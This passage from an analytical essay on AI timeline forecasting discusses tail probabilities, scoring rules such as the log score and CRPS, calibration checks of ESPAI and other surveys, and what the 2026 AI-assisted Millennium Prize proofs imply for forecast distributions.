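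The team's three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for slightly more confidence. Comparing the methods tests the choice of trend to extrapolate, but not the shape of the input ranges, which could be wrong in all three. The methods also aren't fully independent, because the same people set the parameters for all of them and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

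Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, thought the model's tails were too thin. With his parameters, it gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that it arrives after January 2035.

He also directly set the late tail of a second forecast, the time from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In each run, he caps this time at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. A wait of more than ten years is therefore possible in only a quarter of the runs, so its probability is a quarter of what the model would otherwise give. These caps are as much a matter of judgment as the choice between a gamma and a lognormal, but they are easier to dispute because a reader who thinks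 such a long wait is more likely can see which number to change.

Part of the difference between these late tails and ESPAI's may come from what the forecasts assume rather than from disagreement about the technology. Since the 2026 update, the team has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. This condition leaves out some of the reasons for a long wait. The team admits that it hadn't been clear about the condition before. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some members had assumed there would be none.

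## Checking tail probabilities against what happened

Modellers can argue about a tail, as Halstead did when he capped the longest waits, but only outcomes can show whether it was right, and one outcome is rarely enough. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 2% chance of arriving within three years, its arrival in that time doesn't prove the forecast wrong. About one in fifty such milestones should arrive in time, and checking this requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

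### Scoring rules

The simplest check is to count how many milestones arrived before their 10% dates and how many had not arrived by their 90% dates. If people's dates are calibrated, each group should contain about one milestone in ten. The count has to include milestones that haven't arrived yet, because leaving them out drops late arrivals and makes the share of early ones too high.

The *log score* applies to the whole forecast curve. If the milestone arrives at time T, the score is −ln f(T), where f is the forecast's density. If it hasn't arrived by time t, the score is −ln S(t), where S(t) is the forecast probability that it arrives after t. Lower is better. Halving the probability of what happened always adds 0.69 to the score, whether it falls from 50% to 25% or from 1% to 0.5%, so the log score is sensitive to tails.

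The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is the rule from the section on linear pools that adds up squared gaps between two curves:

CRPS = ∫ w(t) · (F(t) − H(t))² dt

Here H(t) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterward. The weight w(t) is always 1 in the ordinary version. To focus on the early tail, an analyst can set w(t) to 1 for the first few years and 0 after that.

The table scores the Weibull and lognormal curves that both give 10% by year 5 and 90% by year 50.

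| | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of arrival within 1 year | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| Log score if it arrives at year 1 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| CRPS if it arrives at year 1 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| CRPS over the first 5 years, if it arrives at year 1 | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| CRPS over the first 5 years, if it arrives after year 5 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The Weibull gave arrival within one year eleven times the probability that the lognormal did, but the lognormal has the better ordinary CRPS. Its median is 15.8 years, against 20.4 for the Weibull, so it loses less over the middle decades. Weighting the first five years puts the Weibull ahead, but only by 3%, because small probabilities still contribute very little once they are squared.

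The analyst has to choose the weight before seeing the outcomes and apply it to every milestone. Scoring only the milestones that came surprisingly early rewards whoever predicts early arrival for everything.

### How many milestones a test needs

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. The first expects about 3 of them to happen and the second about 9. An analyst who sides with the second forecaster whenever six or more happen will be wrong about 8% of the time if the first is right, and about 11% of the time if the second is.

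If one forecaster gives each of 30 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance, the expected counts are 0.3 and 0.9. The chance that none happens is 74% if the first forecaster is right and 40% if the second is, so seeing none is only weak evidence for the first. ESPAI's 2023 round covered 45 milestones: 39 tasks, four occupations, HLMI and FAOL.

AI milestones also tend to arrive in clusters. Suppose the 300 events form ten groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.1 between events in the same group. The observed rate then varies as much as it would with about 77 independent events. The expected counts are still 3 and 9, but their standard deviations are about 3.4 and 5.8, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

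Late tails take far longer to check. If a curve from 2023 leaves 2% of its probability beyond 100 years, nobody can check that before 2123. Years without HLMI provide a little evidence in the meantime. Three such years had a probability of 94.8% under the Weibull and 96.8% under the lognormal, which favours the lognormal by a factor of only 1.02.

### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

ESPAI's 2016 round is old enough for a partial test. In February 2023, an analyst published scores for its forecasts on 32 narrow tasks, using the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question. The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it less than a year after choosing to. The analyst therefore subtracted a year from the 6.5 that had passed and used the experts' forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. The analyst counted only public results.

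By this standard, 10 tasks had become feasible, though the analyst thought the number could be from 7 to 15. The experts' answers implied about 9.

| Forecast chance after 5.5 years | Tasks | Became feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

To score the forecasts, the analyst needed a probability at 5.5 years, which usually fell between two of the answers. They rounded down to the last probability reached and used 10% for anything lower. For example, the median answers for writing a good high-school history essay were 2, 7 and 15 years, so the forecast counted as 10%. A straight line between the first two answers gives 38%.

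The average squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Stretching all the experts' dates by a factor of 1.5 raised the error to 0.26, and shrinking them by the same factor raised it to 0.29, so the general pace of the forecasts was about right. Using straight lines instead of rounding raised the error only to 0.22, so the assumption about the gaps barely affects the result.

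The experts did less well at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Ten of the 32 were, or 31%, and someone who had given every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody knew that figure in 2016, but the comparison shows that the experts' score mostly reflects a good estimate of the overall rate.

The early tail has only four forecasts: translating a newly discovered language, winning the Putnam mathematics competition, proving publishable theorems and writing a bestseller. None had come true. If the real chance of each had been 20%, there would still have been a 41% chance that none came true. The analyst also rounded all four forecasts to 10%, so the score couldn't have distinguished a forecast of 5% from one of 0.05%.

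One reader doubted that the good result reflected skill, because respondents in the 2022 round put some milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months. The reader thought AI had already reached at least one other milestone. ESPAI repeats old tasks whether or not its organisers think AI has achieved them, so anyone scoring the later rounds would have to deal with forecasts of things that had already happened.

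### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, an AI Digest survey asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
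| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark medians were accurate, but the revenue median was about half the outcome. An outdated starting figure explains only part of that miss. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still below actual revenue.

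These comparisons test the middle of the forecasts. A tail check would need to count how often outcomes fell below each person's 10% point or above their 90% point.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its published risk level in several categories. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average log score for these forecasts is 0.715, slightly worse than the 0.693 for answering 50% each time. Three events are too few to tell us much, particularly when one company decided all of them. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

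AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the half of forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The year's results therefore don't favour either group's view of HLMI, although, according to the post, the forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks would naively suggest that AI is on track for HLMI by 2030.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts by LEAP, the panel that also forecast AGI, of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. This horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long human experts need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

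On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the record can only rise, the public's median forecast was already too low. The record needed to rise only another 18 minutes to reach the experts' median, with more than seven months left. The comparison is imperfect because the survey stayed open until May 11, so late respondents could have seen the result. Like the 2025 comparisons, it tests only the middle of the forecasts.

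### The Millennium Prize problems

The most striking early-tail case comes from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, ESPAI's 2023 round asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as these, could "solve one without more input from humans". About 250 people answered, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 27 years, in 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

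It happened within three years, when OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move, by finding a case in which the equations break down. The agents took 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. It was the second Millennium Prize problem to be solved and the first solved by AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

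On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, though it improved a related bound, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found no errors in any of the 175,187 modules.

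*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes a collaboration. He had the idea of combining two methods from a simplified setting and steered the work to the right analogue of it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". ESPAI's wording requires a solution "without more input from humans", so the Riemann proof doesn't meet it on its own.

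Navier–Stokes comes much closer. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and the number of agents, but the survey's wording allows people to supply the problem. The agents relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, but any mathematician would also start from published work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Alpöge, appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If it were true, the agents would have had more human input than the survey allowed.

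ESPAI also asked only for the date when the task would be feasible within a year's work. An AI solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours in September 2026, so the milestone was probably feasible by then, and perhaps as early as late 2025.

Other forecasters answered differently worded questions. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal.

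| Forecast | Chances given | Have events met the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 50% by 2050 | Probably, with Navier–Stokes |
| LEAP, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Yes, with both proofs |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 | Only once a journal publishes a qualifying proof |

LEAP's experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

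### What the surprise says about the experts and the curves

A single early arrival is weaker evidence against a probability distribution than a 50% date of 2050 makes it seem. ESPAI's pool for HLMI reached 10% after about four years and 50% after 24. If the pool for the mathematics task had a similar shape, it gave roughly a 7% chance by late 2026. The event was about four times as likely under a rival forecast of 30%, which is meaningful evidence for the rival but leaves room for bad luck. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance to a window that turned out to contain the event, and calibrated forecasters see that happen one time in ten.

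The case also stands out because it was a surprise, so a fair test would score all 39 tasks at the same date. Adding the Riemann proof doesn't double the evidence, because it came ten weeks later and AI had been producing proofs in many fields since early summer.

Some forecasters reacted more strongly. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, multiplying the odds by about 19. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

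The experts' other answers, like those to the mathematics question, suggest that they have recently underestimated progress on several technical questions. The 2023 pool gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving publishable theorems within 22 years, and LEAP's medians for METR's benchmark look too low. In 2025, Cybench scores and revenue also beat the medians, but SWE-Bench Verified scores fell short. The questions overlap too much to say how large the underestimate is.

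The proof says far less about the fitted family. Suppose one respondent gave 27 years for a 50% chance and, in the same proportion as the median HLMI answers, 6.75 years for 10%. Curves through those two answers give these chances of arrival within three years:

| | Chance within 3 years | Share of the first 10% | Log score for arrival within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 3.4% | 34% | 3.37 |
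| Gamma | 3.2% | 32% | 3.44 |
| Lognormal | 2.1% | 21% | 3.86 |

All three curves put 10% of the probability before year 6.75, to match the respondent's answer. The formula determines only how much of that 10% falls in the first three years. In the log score, the respondent's answer contributes −ln 0.10, or 2.30, under every curve, and the formula adds 1.07 under the Weibull and 1.56 under the lognormal. The early proof therefore favours the Weibull over the lognormal by a factor of only 1.6.

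If the task counted as feasible a year earlier, that factor would rise to about 2.5, since the Weibull gives 2.0% by year 2 and the lognormal 0.8%. But whether it counts depends on a judgment about what a laboratory could have done in 2025.

Some forecasters state extreme probabilities directly, without using a formula. Mowshowitz describes Claude giving a 0.05% chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Just before the announcement, the median date on Metaculus was 2035. At a constant hazard, that implies a chance of about 0.8% over 40 days, some 17 times Claude's figure. Claude had reason to go higher still, because being asked the question was a hint that a proof might already exist. Claude later recognised missing that hint as its biggest error.

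To choose between the Weibull and the lognormal, an analyst would have to check how early milestones arrived among those that came before their 10% dates. For respondents like the one above, 34% of those arrivals should come within the first three years under the Weibull and 21% under the lognormal. A test with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the lognormal and a 10% risk of missing the Weibull needs about 90 such arrivals. If the 10% dates are calibrated, only a tenth of milestones will arrive before them, so the test needs about 900 independent milestones, twenty times as many as ESPAI asked about in 2023.
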